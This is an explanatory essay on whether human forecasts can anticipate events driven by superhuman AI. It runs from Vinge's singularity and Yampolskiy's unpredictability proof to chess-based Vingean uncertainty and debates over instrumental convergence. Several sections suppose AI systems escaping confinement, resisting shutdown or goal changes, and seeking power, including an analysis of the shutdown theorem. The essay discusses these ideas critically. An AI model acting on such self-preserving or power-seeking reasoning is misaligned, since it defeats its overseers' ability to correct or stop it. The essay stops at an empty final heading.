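# Can human concepts and forecasts anticipate events driven by greater-than-human intelligence?

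## What is being claimed when the future beyond superhuman AI is called unknowable?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history when a greater-than-human intelligence appears and makes later events hard or impossible for humans to predict or understand. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the term this meaning in the early 1980s. Others use it for rapid technological progress in general, or for machines that improve themselves. Vinge thought that the concepts, theories and models people use to describe and explain events would fail once something smarter than us was driving those events.

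*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind, proposes a threshold for superintelligence. It defines "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a system about as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks, and a superintelligence as a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. For example, if tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, a superintelligence would reliably beat them, and do it in perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, does not qualify because it is superhuman in only one domain. Vinge required only a machine smarter than any individual human, so a singularity in his sense could come well before a system meets DeepMind's threshold.

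In December 2026 AI systems are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI by this definition. Genewein and colleagues list among the year's results a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. They also list a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs written for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. An AI system also helped translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

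### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" first appears in this context in an obituary, Ulam's (1958) *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is a one-sentence paraphrase and mentions neither intelligent machines nor a limit to forecasting. Von Neumann was himself a keen forecaster. Ulam found most of his guesses about the run-up to the Second World War amazingly correct, though the calamity he expected soon after it never came. Vinge later took von Neumann to have meant that the situation would become unknowable, which reads a good deal into the sentence, since a way of life can end while people remain able to describe what replaces it.

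In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good discussed prediction only briefly. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He professed ignorance only about those design principles, and in the next sentence he guessed anyway that people would probably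 build the machine in their own image.

In the 1960s, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Author Vernor Vinge*, Vinge proposed a story about a human with amplified intelligence to John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*. Campbell rejected it, saying, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang tells the same anecdote and explains that a novelist has to decide what such a character does, but has only a novelist's intelligence to work with. Chiang says earlier authors mostly avoided this problem. In J. D. Beresford's 1911 novel *The Hampdenshire Wonder*, generally considered the first fictional treatment of superhuman intelligence, the boy genius dies before he can do much.

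Vinge first called the problem a singularity on a panel at an AI conference in 1982, and then in a short opinion piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the passage. Humans will soon create intelligences greater than their own, Vinge wrote, and when they do, "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". This is a stronger claim than saying that humans will fail to foresee what happens. His evidence still came from fiction. He said that an author who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between so that the world stays intelligible.

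Vinge presented the full argument ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) named four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, large computer networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge expected one of them to succeed between 2005 and 2030. He argued mainly by analogy with animals, which adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run "what-ifs" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran those simulations even faster would, he argued, leave us about as far behind as we have left the animals. At that point "our old models must be discarded". He reported that the writers who tried hardest to extrapolate technology already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

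Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He credited Good with describing the runaway growth in machine intelligence, but not its most disturbing consequence, that a machine that intelligent would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge's essay also distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, sped up and run for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. A fast human-like mind would be hard to keep up with, but people could presumably study its work afterwards at their own pace. A strongly superhuman mind is therefore more likely to be unintelligible.

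Vinge never quite resolved the tension in this view. His essay describes an opaque wall across the future but makes many forecasts about what lies beyond it. He argued that superhuman machines would escape confinement, that human extinction was possible, and that minds of about human ability would end up doing lowly jobs inside larger systems. He offered these as guesses, but anyone who took the wall literally would have no basis even for guessing.

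### Three things called "singularity"

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the philosopher-futurist Anders Sandberg found nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and sorted the main ones into three groups.

Accelerating change is exponential or faster growth in technology, along with the economic growth and social change it brings. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is its best-known proponent. An intelligence explosion is Good's feedback loop, in which smarter systems make still smarter ones. A prediction horizon is the point past which an observer's forecasts are no better than uninformed guesses. Sandberg credits this sense to Vinge.

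None of these implies the others. Technology could accelerate along a predictable curve, and Kurzweil makes his forecasts by extending such curves. An intelligence explosion could lead to an outcome that people had foreseen. A superhuman mind that never improved itself could still baffle everyone. The philosophers who now debate the "singularity hypothesis" mostly mean the intelligence explosion. Thorstad (2024) describes the hypothesized result as a discontinuity in history beyond which our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents. That description includes a prediction about what will matter after the discontinuity, so the philosophers' hypothesis could be true even if Vinge's is false.

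Accelerating change does make forecasts less certain, but in a more ordinary way. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", the amount of computing hardware adjusted for the efficiency of the programs that run on it, grows about tenfold a year. Suppose the true figure is between eightfold and twelvefold. After ten years, the high estimate is about 58 times the low one (1.5 to the tenth power). The forecaster is very unsure of a number, but the concepts used to make the forecast still apply, and the uncertainty does not depend on a superior mind.

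### What the physics metaphor carries

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where an expression stops giving a definite, finite value, as 1/x does at zero. The equations of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, break down in this way at the center of a black hole. An event horizon surrounds the center, and no light escapes from inside it. To explain Vinge's borrowing of the term, the Long Now Foundation quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that at the singularity "our ability to predict the future would break down".

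Readers have often assumed that a technological singularity must involve something infinite, and in some growth models it does. Sandberg discusses a model in which knowledge X grows at the rate gX^φ, where g is a constant. If φ equals 1, X grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals, and is finite at every date. If φ equals 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. When the first takes ten years, the second takes five and the third two and a half, and X reaches infinity in year twenty. As Sandberg points out, hardly anyone believes this would really happen, since other factors would intervene first, and the word "singularity" has led some critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

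In 1998, Vinge rejected the reading of "singularity" as a point where something becomes infinite, calling that reading probably the greatest weakness of the name. He had meant the metaphor to describe a point at which "a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated description. This claim is much weaker than that of an opaque wall, because it allows that such a description exists.

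Comparing the future to a black hole is also a weaker claim than it seems. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, Vinge said the image appealed to him because only a few types of information come out of a black hole. According to general relativity, an outside observer can still learn a settled black hole's mass, electric charge and spin. Taken literally, the comparison leaves room for coarse-grained prediction, which forecasts large-scale features and leaves the details open.

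An event horizon also hides things only from observers who stay outside it. Vinge recalled a friend in robotics who accepted everything except the claim that the future would be unintelligible. The friend thought it would make sense to anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence". Vinge agreed that people who had amplified their own intelligence would understand the new world, but said it would be unintelligible "to the likes of you and me".

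The image of an event horizon has recently changed in meaning. In the skeptical essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) traces it from Vinge's 1983 piece to two technology executives in 2025. Elon Musk placed humanity "on the event horizon of the singularity", and Sam Altman of OpenAI thought we were already past it. Klainerman takes the horizon here to mean a point of no return, at which AI begins to improve itself. People may be unable to turn back from such a point and still be able to predict what comes after it.

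### The 1998 symposium

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he invited 34 people to comment on it (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Thirteen did, Vinge replied to each, and two weeks of open discussion followed on a mailing list. Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were invited but did not comment. Vinge noticed that his critics had usually doubted that anyone could build a human-level machine, while this group mostly did not dispute this and instead challenged the claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

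The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ideas in the word "singularity": Verticality, that technological development becomes extremely fast; Superintelligence, that machines come to exceed human intelligence; and Unpredictability, that nobody can know what follows. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three belonged to the definition. It was unclear, for example, whether a singularity would have occurred if the first two came true and people still forecast successfully. Bostrom regretted that some people had made Unpredictability part of the meaning. He argued that it is a very strong claim, because it denies that anything can be known about the later world, and that anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, having no idea what present actions would lead to. This doesn't prove the claim false, but anyone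 who warns of the dangers, as Vinge did, can't consistently hold it in full.

Vinge accepted some of this. He called verticality a plausible side effect of superintelligence, and Hanson kept pressing him on it in the discussion. Hanson thought that most people would grant such changes over a billion years, and that Vinge's radical step was to fit them into a few years. Max More, another commenter, expected a drawn-out "Surge" instead of a sudden break. Vinge now stated his starting point on unknowability more carefully, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He still considered this mild version very credible. His intuition also favored the strong version, but he admitted that he had no "killer argument" for it.

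He had also come to find it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a human's, but would draw on vast unconscious machinery, like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. People could imagine a mind like that fairly well.

This partial retreat didn't last. In an interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, in *Vernor Vinge* (2003), Vinge again described the later world as "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity" and said that his opinions had not changed in any substantial way. He seems to have believed the strong version but thought he could defend only the mild one.

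### Four claims of rising strength

"Unknowable" can thus mean several things, and an argument that supports one of them may do nothing for the next.

1. We cannot predict the actions. Nobody can say in advance which steps a superhuman intelligence will take. Campbell's letter and Good's remark about design principles need no more than this.
2. We cannot predict the outcomes. Even the broad results, such as whether humans survive, lie past the prediction horizon.
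3. We could not understand the events even afterwards, with the results in front of us and as much time as we liked.
4. No human method could ever supply the knowledge. Better theories, longer study and patient explanation by the machine itself would all fail.

Vinge's favorite illustration concerns the third claim. He told Lightspeed that Mark Twain, if brought to the present, would come up to speed in a day or two, but that nobody could explain our world to a goldfish. Past inventions had consequences that nobody expected, but people could understand them once they had happened. The claim therefore depends on whether humans would be to a superintelligence as Twain is to us or as the goldfish is. Hanson thought that the goldfish comparison doesn't fit a mind with human-level understanding.

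The claims are ordered by ambition, but they do not form a simple chain of implication. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from recurring cycles without knowing the physics behind them, and a person might likewise forecast what a superintelligence will bring about without ever grasping how. People can also explain an event they did not predict, as when historians explain a revolution that no one at the time saw coming.

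The fourth claim, the strongest, depends on who counts as "human". Vinge granted that people with amplified intelligence would find the later world intelligible. If those people are still human, then amplification is a human method that works, and his concession contradicts the claim. If they aren't, the claim applies only to people with unamplified brains like ours.

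## Can a weaker mind predict what a stronger one will do?

The mildest of the four claims is that nobody can predict which steps a superhuman intelligence will take. People usually argue for it with an example from chess. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion Garry Kasparov by 4–2 in 1996 and won the rematch by 3.5–2.5 a year later, according to *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026). Anyone who could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make each turn could have played those moves against Kasparov and done as well as the computer. Hardly anyone could play that well, so hardly anyone could have predicted Deep Blue's moves.

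*Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, makes the general claim that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The article adds that this holds for people working without a machine's help.

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the argument into a proof by contradiction. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. The proof has four steps:

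1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

Yampolskiy also mentions Rice's theorem, which limits what any program can work out about other programs, but the proof makes no use of it.

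### What the proof leaves open

The proof works only if "accurately predict" means getting every decision right. A chess player might guess each of a stronger opponent's moves with 90 percent reliability. If the guesses are independent, her chance of getting every move right in a 40-move game is 0.9 to the 40th power, or about 1.5 percent. She will almost never predict a whole game, as Yampolskiy concludes, but she still knows a great deal about how her opponent plays. She may also lose every game, because the few moves she misses can be the ones that decide it. Predicting most of the moves doesn't make her as smart as her opponent, so the contradiction the proof relies on doesn't arise.

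Yampolskiy concedes that unpredictability does not rule out statistical predictions that beat random guessing, and only limits how good they can get. He also thinks that people can typically predict the overall behavior of an intelligent system without knowing the steps in between, much as they predict ordinary physical processes without following each atom. He concludes that perfectly safe AI is impossible but safer AI is not. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) are more critical of the proof in *Impossibility Results in AI*. In their table of impossibility theorems, they mark it as not fully rigorous and question its definition of "superhuman". They point out that it leaves room for imperfect predictions that are precise enough to be useful, and ask how much predictability would be sufficient, which the proof does not establish.

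The move from step 2 to step 3 is also weaker than it looks, because a person can know what a superintelligence will decide without having worked it out. The superintelligence might announce its plans, or the person might run a copy of it and see what the copy does. In the second case, the person and the copy together match the superintelligence, but the person is no smarter than before.

In a comment on Arbital's article, a reader suggests predicting Deep Blue's moves with pencil and paper, by working through its calculations one line at a time. This would work in principle, but Deep Blue examined billions of positions, and checking one per second would take about 32 years per billion. A second computer could keep pace, but running a copy has other difficulties. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a book-length argument against building superintelligence, notes that today's general AI systems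 have randomness in their outputs, so the same input does not always lead to the same answer. A copy would therefore show only what the original might do, unless you also reproduced its random draws. You would also have to feed the copy everything the original is going to see, which is hard if the original acts in the open world. And if the system might be dangerous, running a second one is not obviously safe.

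Prediction can also succeed when one option clearly stands out. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer. You can trace the physics of its circuits, follow its program, or find the best move and assume the computer will play it. Dennett thought the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for the first two methods to be practical, which left the third. He saw that it fails if no single move is best, or if the computer is better than you at finding the best move. Vinge's principle generalizes that last case. But if a king is in check and has only one legal escape, a beginner can predict the strongest program's move with certainty. If a program has just lost its queen and can recapture, and every alternative is hopeless, the beginner's prediction will be almost as reliable.

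People can measure how often a weaker player could have predicted a stronger one's move in real chess games. *Four Data Science Curveballs*, a set of slides on chess statistics, defines a score for how often a human player chooses the move that a chess program ranks first. Such programs are now vastly stronger than any human, but each time the two agree, the human could have predicted the program's choice by deciding what they would play themselves.

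Exact prediction can fail even when neither mind is superior. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) shows that perfectly rational players of equal ability cannot always learn to predict each other. It describes a feedback loop in which one player acts on a prediction, the opponent sees the action and changes course, and the prediction becomes wrong. Brcic and Yampolskiy explain that this happens in games where players are unsure of each other's payoffs, and that stronger assumptions can make the players predictable again.

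A system can surprise us even if it is less capable than we are. The AI-safety researcher Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of an AI that searches among options that humans find hard to think about. He thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. So the mildest of the four claims is true if it means that people cannot predict every step exactly and unaided, but the same is true of colleagues, rivals and markets that nobody would call superhuman. For a superhuman intelligence to be a break in history, more than its exact steps must be unpredictable.

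### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

White has 20 legal first moves in chess, and someone who knows nothing about openings can give each one a probability of 5 percent. This forecast is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the events happen, since exactly one of the 20 moves, or 5 percent, will be played. But it is nearly useless, because it would be the same for a world champion and a beginner.

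Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes a thought experiment in which, on every turn, you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make. A second player, RandomBlue, then draws its moves from those probabilities. If you gave every move the same probability, RandomBlue plays completely at random. In any position, your forecast of the next move is the same for both players. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue, while anyone who plays chess at all expects to beat a player that moves at random.

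This seems paradoxical, since a game is just a series of moves. If you could multiply your forecast probabilities along every possible line of play, you would get a forecast of the result. That forecast would be correct for RandomBlue but wrong for Deep Blue, because Deep Blue departs from your expectations when its search has found a better move, not at random. Over a whole game, these departures add up in its favor. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would also see the better moves and expect Deep Blue to make them, so its forecasts of the moves and of the result would agree. Ours disagree because we can't do the calculation.

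The same difference explains why a surprising move is bad news from one player and good news from the other. Suppose that Deep Blue can either make a safe recapture or sacrifice its queen. You think there is a 2 percent chance that the sacrifice works, and you trust Deep Blue to play it if and only if it does. You therefore assign a probability of 2 percent to the sacrifice and 98 percent to the recapture, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. If Deep Blue sacrifices its queen, the sacrifice works and you are losing. If RandomBlue does, there is still only a 2 percent chance that the sacrifice works, because the move was chosen at random, and you have very probably won a queen for nothing.

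Strong programs do make moves like this. In 2003 Deep Junior, another chess program, made a famous bishop sacrifice against Kasparov in the fifth game of a match that ended 3–3. Most players would happily take a bishop from a beginner, but they should think for a long time before taking one from a program that can hold Kasparov to a draw.

This reasoning depends on knowing that the opponent is strong and working properly. Dennett warned that anyone who predicts a machine's behavior by assuming it is well designed will fail to predict the effects of its design flaws. If a bug made Deep Blue give away its queen, you might mistake the blunder for a brilliant plan and resign.

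Arbital calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty", in which you are unsure what a smarter agent will do next but confident of the result it will bring about. The article points out that this contradicts the idea that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves. It responds directly to the opaque wall Vinge described, at least for cases that resemble chess.

### How confidence in the result grows with the gap

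The Elo system, which chess organizations use to rate players, puts numbers on this. Let D be the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. The stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

With no rating gap, each player's expected score per game, E, is 0.5. With a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so the stronger player's E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a gap of 800 points, 10^(−2) is 0.01, so it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Every additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten.

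As the gap in skill between the players widens, the result becomes nearly certain, but a bystander's ability to predict the moves does not improve in the same way. If anything, it gets worse, because the stronger player finds ideas that the bystander would never consider. With 20 legal moves, though, it cannot fall below the one chance in 20 that blind guessing achieves.

By the same formula, Deep Blue's 3.5 points out of six in 1997, a score of 0.58, correspond to a lead of only about 58 rating points. Six games are far too few to establish a rating, so this is just an illustration. Someone watching that match had good reason to be unsure of both the moves and the winner. An observer can be confident of the outcome only if the gap is large and they know which player is stronger.

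An Elo rating simplifies skill to a single number. apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025) quotes a fictional character who describes an Elo gap as many small differences in skill that mostly favor the same player, weighted by how often each kind of position comes up. A player can be weaker overall and still better at endgames. The more important limitation here is that ratings are calculated from the results of earlier games, so they can't be used to forecast the results of an agent that has never played, or has only played a different game.

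### Where the principle fails, and what chess supplies

Vinge's principle does not hold in games simple enough for a person to master completely. In noughts and crosses, anyone who has learned the basic strategy can force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent. A superintelligence may still choose between equally good squares in a way you can't guess, but none of them will let it win. Computers have solved draughts too, but no human could memorize the solution, so an unaided player is no better off than in chess. The exception therefore applies only when the person making the prediction knows the perfect play.

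Noughts and crosses is simple only as long as the opponent sticks to the board. Yudkowsky imagines a program that turns its circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player in the face. The example is silly, but it shows that every game takes place inside a world much more complicated than the game. People can be confident that an ordinary chess program won't do this, but a general AI system is not restricted to playing a game. *Keep the Future Human* notes that a chess program may make moves that no human could predict, but will not generally do anything except play chess.

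The confidence people have about chess results depends on several things that the world outside often fails to provide.

Predicting the outcome a stronger mind will bring about depends partly on knowing its goal. Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence* compares predicting Kasparov's victory with getting a lift to the airport from a friend in an unfamiliar city. You can predict that you will reach the airport without being able to predict any of the turns. This requires believing that your friend wants you to catch your flight, can plan a route and knows the city. If your friend secretly had another destination in mind, your forecast would be wrong, and the first few turns would probably not reveal this. Yampolskiy similarly points out that in most real situations, people may know an AI system's goal only in vague terms, such as "make the world better", or not precisely at all. Whether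 one could still predict anything useful without knowing the goal depends on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means.

Even when you know a stronger mind's goal, you can predict less about the outcome than you might expect. If you know that White will win a chess game, you still don't know which black pieces will be left on the board, because White cares about capturing them only as a means to checkmate. Yampolskiy observes that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. Human survival may be a similar detail to a superintelligence, in which case being confident that it will achieve its goal doesn't help us predict whether humans would survive.

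Chess also has fixed rules, which determine every possible move. Without a complete list of moves, nobody could make even the useless forecast that gives each one 5 percent. In the real world, people don't know all the options and may not recognize a good one when they see it. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. Running river water over the walls would make sense to this person, but the sketch wouldn't, because an air conditioner relies on physics that nobody had yet discovered. If a superintelligence knows facts of that kind, humans might fail to predict its action even if they saw the plan.

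Nothing in chess happens by chance, so greater skill nearly always gives a player an advantage. In pinball, small errors grow quickly. AI Impacts, a research group, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with every bounce, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has become as large as the disks the ball is hitting. No player, however intelligent, could plan a longer series of bounces than that. In such domains, a wider gap in ability does not make the result more certain. Many real situations are partly like chess and partly like pinball.

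### Finney's insects

In the online discussion that followed Hanson's 1998 symposium, the software developer Hal Finney addressed the popular analogy that superhuman minds are to humans as humans are to insects. If so, trying to understand them seems hopeless. In a post to the Extropians email list (1998), Finney accepted the analogy for the sake of argument and asked what it implies.

Finney pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything, so we learn little from their failure to understand people. A fairer test is whether their instincts, which amount to a rough model of the world, still work when the world has humans in it. Finney thought they worked reasonably well. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, some of whom do want to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived around humans without any notion of what humans are doing. Finney concluded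 that people might likewise correctly predict some aspects of superhuman behavior, at the level of detail that people can grasp, even if the thinking behind it remained far beyond them.

This reply to the analogy succeeds. Even a mind as far below us as an insect's can have expectations about us that come true, so a huge gap in intelligence does not by itself make all prediction impossible. Twelve days later, in the same discussion, Vinge still expected the change to be about as great as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, or a goldfish. But if Finney is right, that comparison doesn't show that the future is unknowable.

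The argument gives much less reassurance about how useful the predictions would be. Finney's examples are mostly insects that did well. The instinct that saves a butterfly from a net doesn't protect it when a farmer ploughs the meadow or sprays insecticide, and survival is surely one of an insect's purposes. The butterfly models humans as large moving animals, but its model leaves out agriculture, which matters more to its survival. By analogy, people might correctly predict the parts of a superintelligence's behavior that resemble things they have seen before, but miss the part that determines what happens to them.

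A further problem is that insects acquired their predictions through natural selection rather than reasoning. Over many generations, cockroaches whose instincts failed died out, and the survivors' instincts came to fit human habits. A species that breeds quickly and in large numbers can adapt this way. Humans could not, particularly if what they had to adapt to was changing faster than they were.

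In other respects people are much better placed than insects. They can notice that a prediction has failed and quickly revise it, and they can question a machine that talks. They also build the machine, whereas insects had no influence over what humans would be like. In a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom argued that since people will create the first superintelligences, they should be able to influence what those minds value, and that a mind with very advanced technology would reshape the world to fit its values. On that view, people can predict the world after a singularity by finding out what the makers of the first superintelligences will want.

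## Can outcomes be predicted from a machine's goals?

Bostrom developed this idea in his contribution to the 1998 symposium and called it the "track hypothesis". He thought only a few values were plausible for the people likely to build the first superintelligence. A forecaster could therefore list those values, work out what the world would look like if each were maximized, and expect the world to settle into one of those end states. The goal would determine the end state, though the steps toward it might remain obscure, as in Vingean uncertainty.

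Bostrom also made two forecasts that did not depend on a superintelligence having particular values. He expected it to colonize space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also expected economic rationality to predict some of what agents would do if several independent ones were competing. For example, a trader who keeps selling at a loss runs out of things to sell, whatever the trader ultimately wants.

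He admitted that knowing the value might not tell us much. If the builders wanted to maximize pleasure, someone would still have to work out which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, and nobody today could imagine what living in it would feel like. He also assumed that the builders would get the machine they intended. He wrote that a superintelligence devoted to making park benches was possible, but that it was hard to see why anyone would build one. By 2014 he had come to think that a machine with goals nobody wanted was more likely, so the question for forecasters became what they could say about a machine whose goals they didn't know.

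### Forecasting without the goal

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that most highly capable systems would have some goals in common. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will expect fewer of them if someone destroys it or changes its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to gather resources and improve itself. The same is true of a machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi. In 2012 Bostrom refined this argument into the thesis of instrumental convergence and combined it with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any final goal.

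If he is right, we can predict some of a machine's behavior without knowing what the machine is for. The online article *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of finding a huge alien machine strung with superconducting cables. We could tell that somebody had built it for a purpose long before we knew the purpose, because many different purposes would lead to a machine like that.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims. The first is that things like power and money would help agents achieve many different goals. The second is that many agents will pursue them. The first doesn't imply the second. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Most people want some money but very few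 want to rule the world, so a forecast of catastrophe needs a third claim, that many agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The best-known attempt to prove the thesis is a theorem by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A state gives the agent more power if, averaged over many possible reward functions, it can collect more reward from there. In symbols,

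Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state gets that state's reward forever, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3.

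The theorem is about which choices are best under most reward functions. Suppose an agent faces two doors, one leading to permanent shutdown and the other to a hallway with three rooms, any of which it can stay in forever. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four final states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6. In the other 18, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward avoids shutdown. With a thousand rooms, shutdown would be the best choice in only one of every 1,001 assignments. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for environments with the right symmetries, and apply it to the video game Pac-Man, where most reward functions favor staying alive.

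The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally and can see the whole state of its environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, drops the assumption of optimality and extends the result to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing some setting can redirect the agent toward different outcomes. Neither version shows that the agent will harm anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents disempower others.

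The theorem also counts every assignment of rewards equally, although, as its authors acknowledge, designers try to choose good ones. Thorstad shows how much the result depends on this counting by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can do only harmless things such as counting sheep. In the example with two doors, putting ten sheep-counting states behind the door that had led to shutdown would make it the best choice in 10 cases out of 13. If we accept what the theorem implies about shutdown, we should also accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, and the danger would be easy to avoid. But if we think a sophisticated agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being off, we can't conclude much from the number of states.

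I think this objection rules out using the theorem as a forecast. The mathematics is correct, but "most reward functions" refers to most of the possible ones, and forecasting requires knowing which ones training is likely to produce.

### If the goals really were random

Other philosophers have granted that the goals are random and asked what follows. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. She may care about how she gets somewhere as well as where she ends up. If she faces a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is seizing power.

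Gallow does find that Sia is weakly biased toward acts that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or give her more choices later. To illustrate the last bias, suppose she can take one prize today or wait and choose from four others. Today's prize has only a one-in-five chance of being the one she wants most, so she will probably wait.

But a bias toward further choices can favor risking death. Suppose that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she lives. Roulette leads to more choices, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play. Gallow also stresses that a more likely choice can still be unlikely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either.

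Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies that the thesis contains more truth than this suggests. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything a second position does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends that range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

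But real choices usually involve giving something up, and then the ranking can fail. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 percent, leaving the others at about 8 percent each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest prefers the first position, because it is then certain to be happy. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 25 percent instead of 11. Nobody can say which position offers more power, in a sense that predicts behavior, without knowing something about the agent's goals.

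Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an agent that maximizes its expected satisfaction, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. The thesis therefore predicts much more about a machine that could easily take over the world than about one that has many rivals, for which seeking power is risky. For Vinge's question, this means the forecast is strongest in the situation where people would most want one.

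In a reply to critics of their work, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still hold that instrumental convergence suggests AI systems will seek power and self-preservation. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), dispute goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow found most plausible. They argue that an agent that drops a goal does not fail to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. Their argument concerns what rationality requires. A machine that chooses each step according to how well the future would satisfy its present goals would still protect those goals, so whether the forecast of goal preservation holds depends on how the machine makes decisions.

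### The easy call

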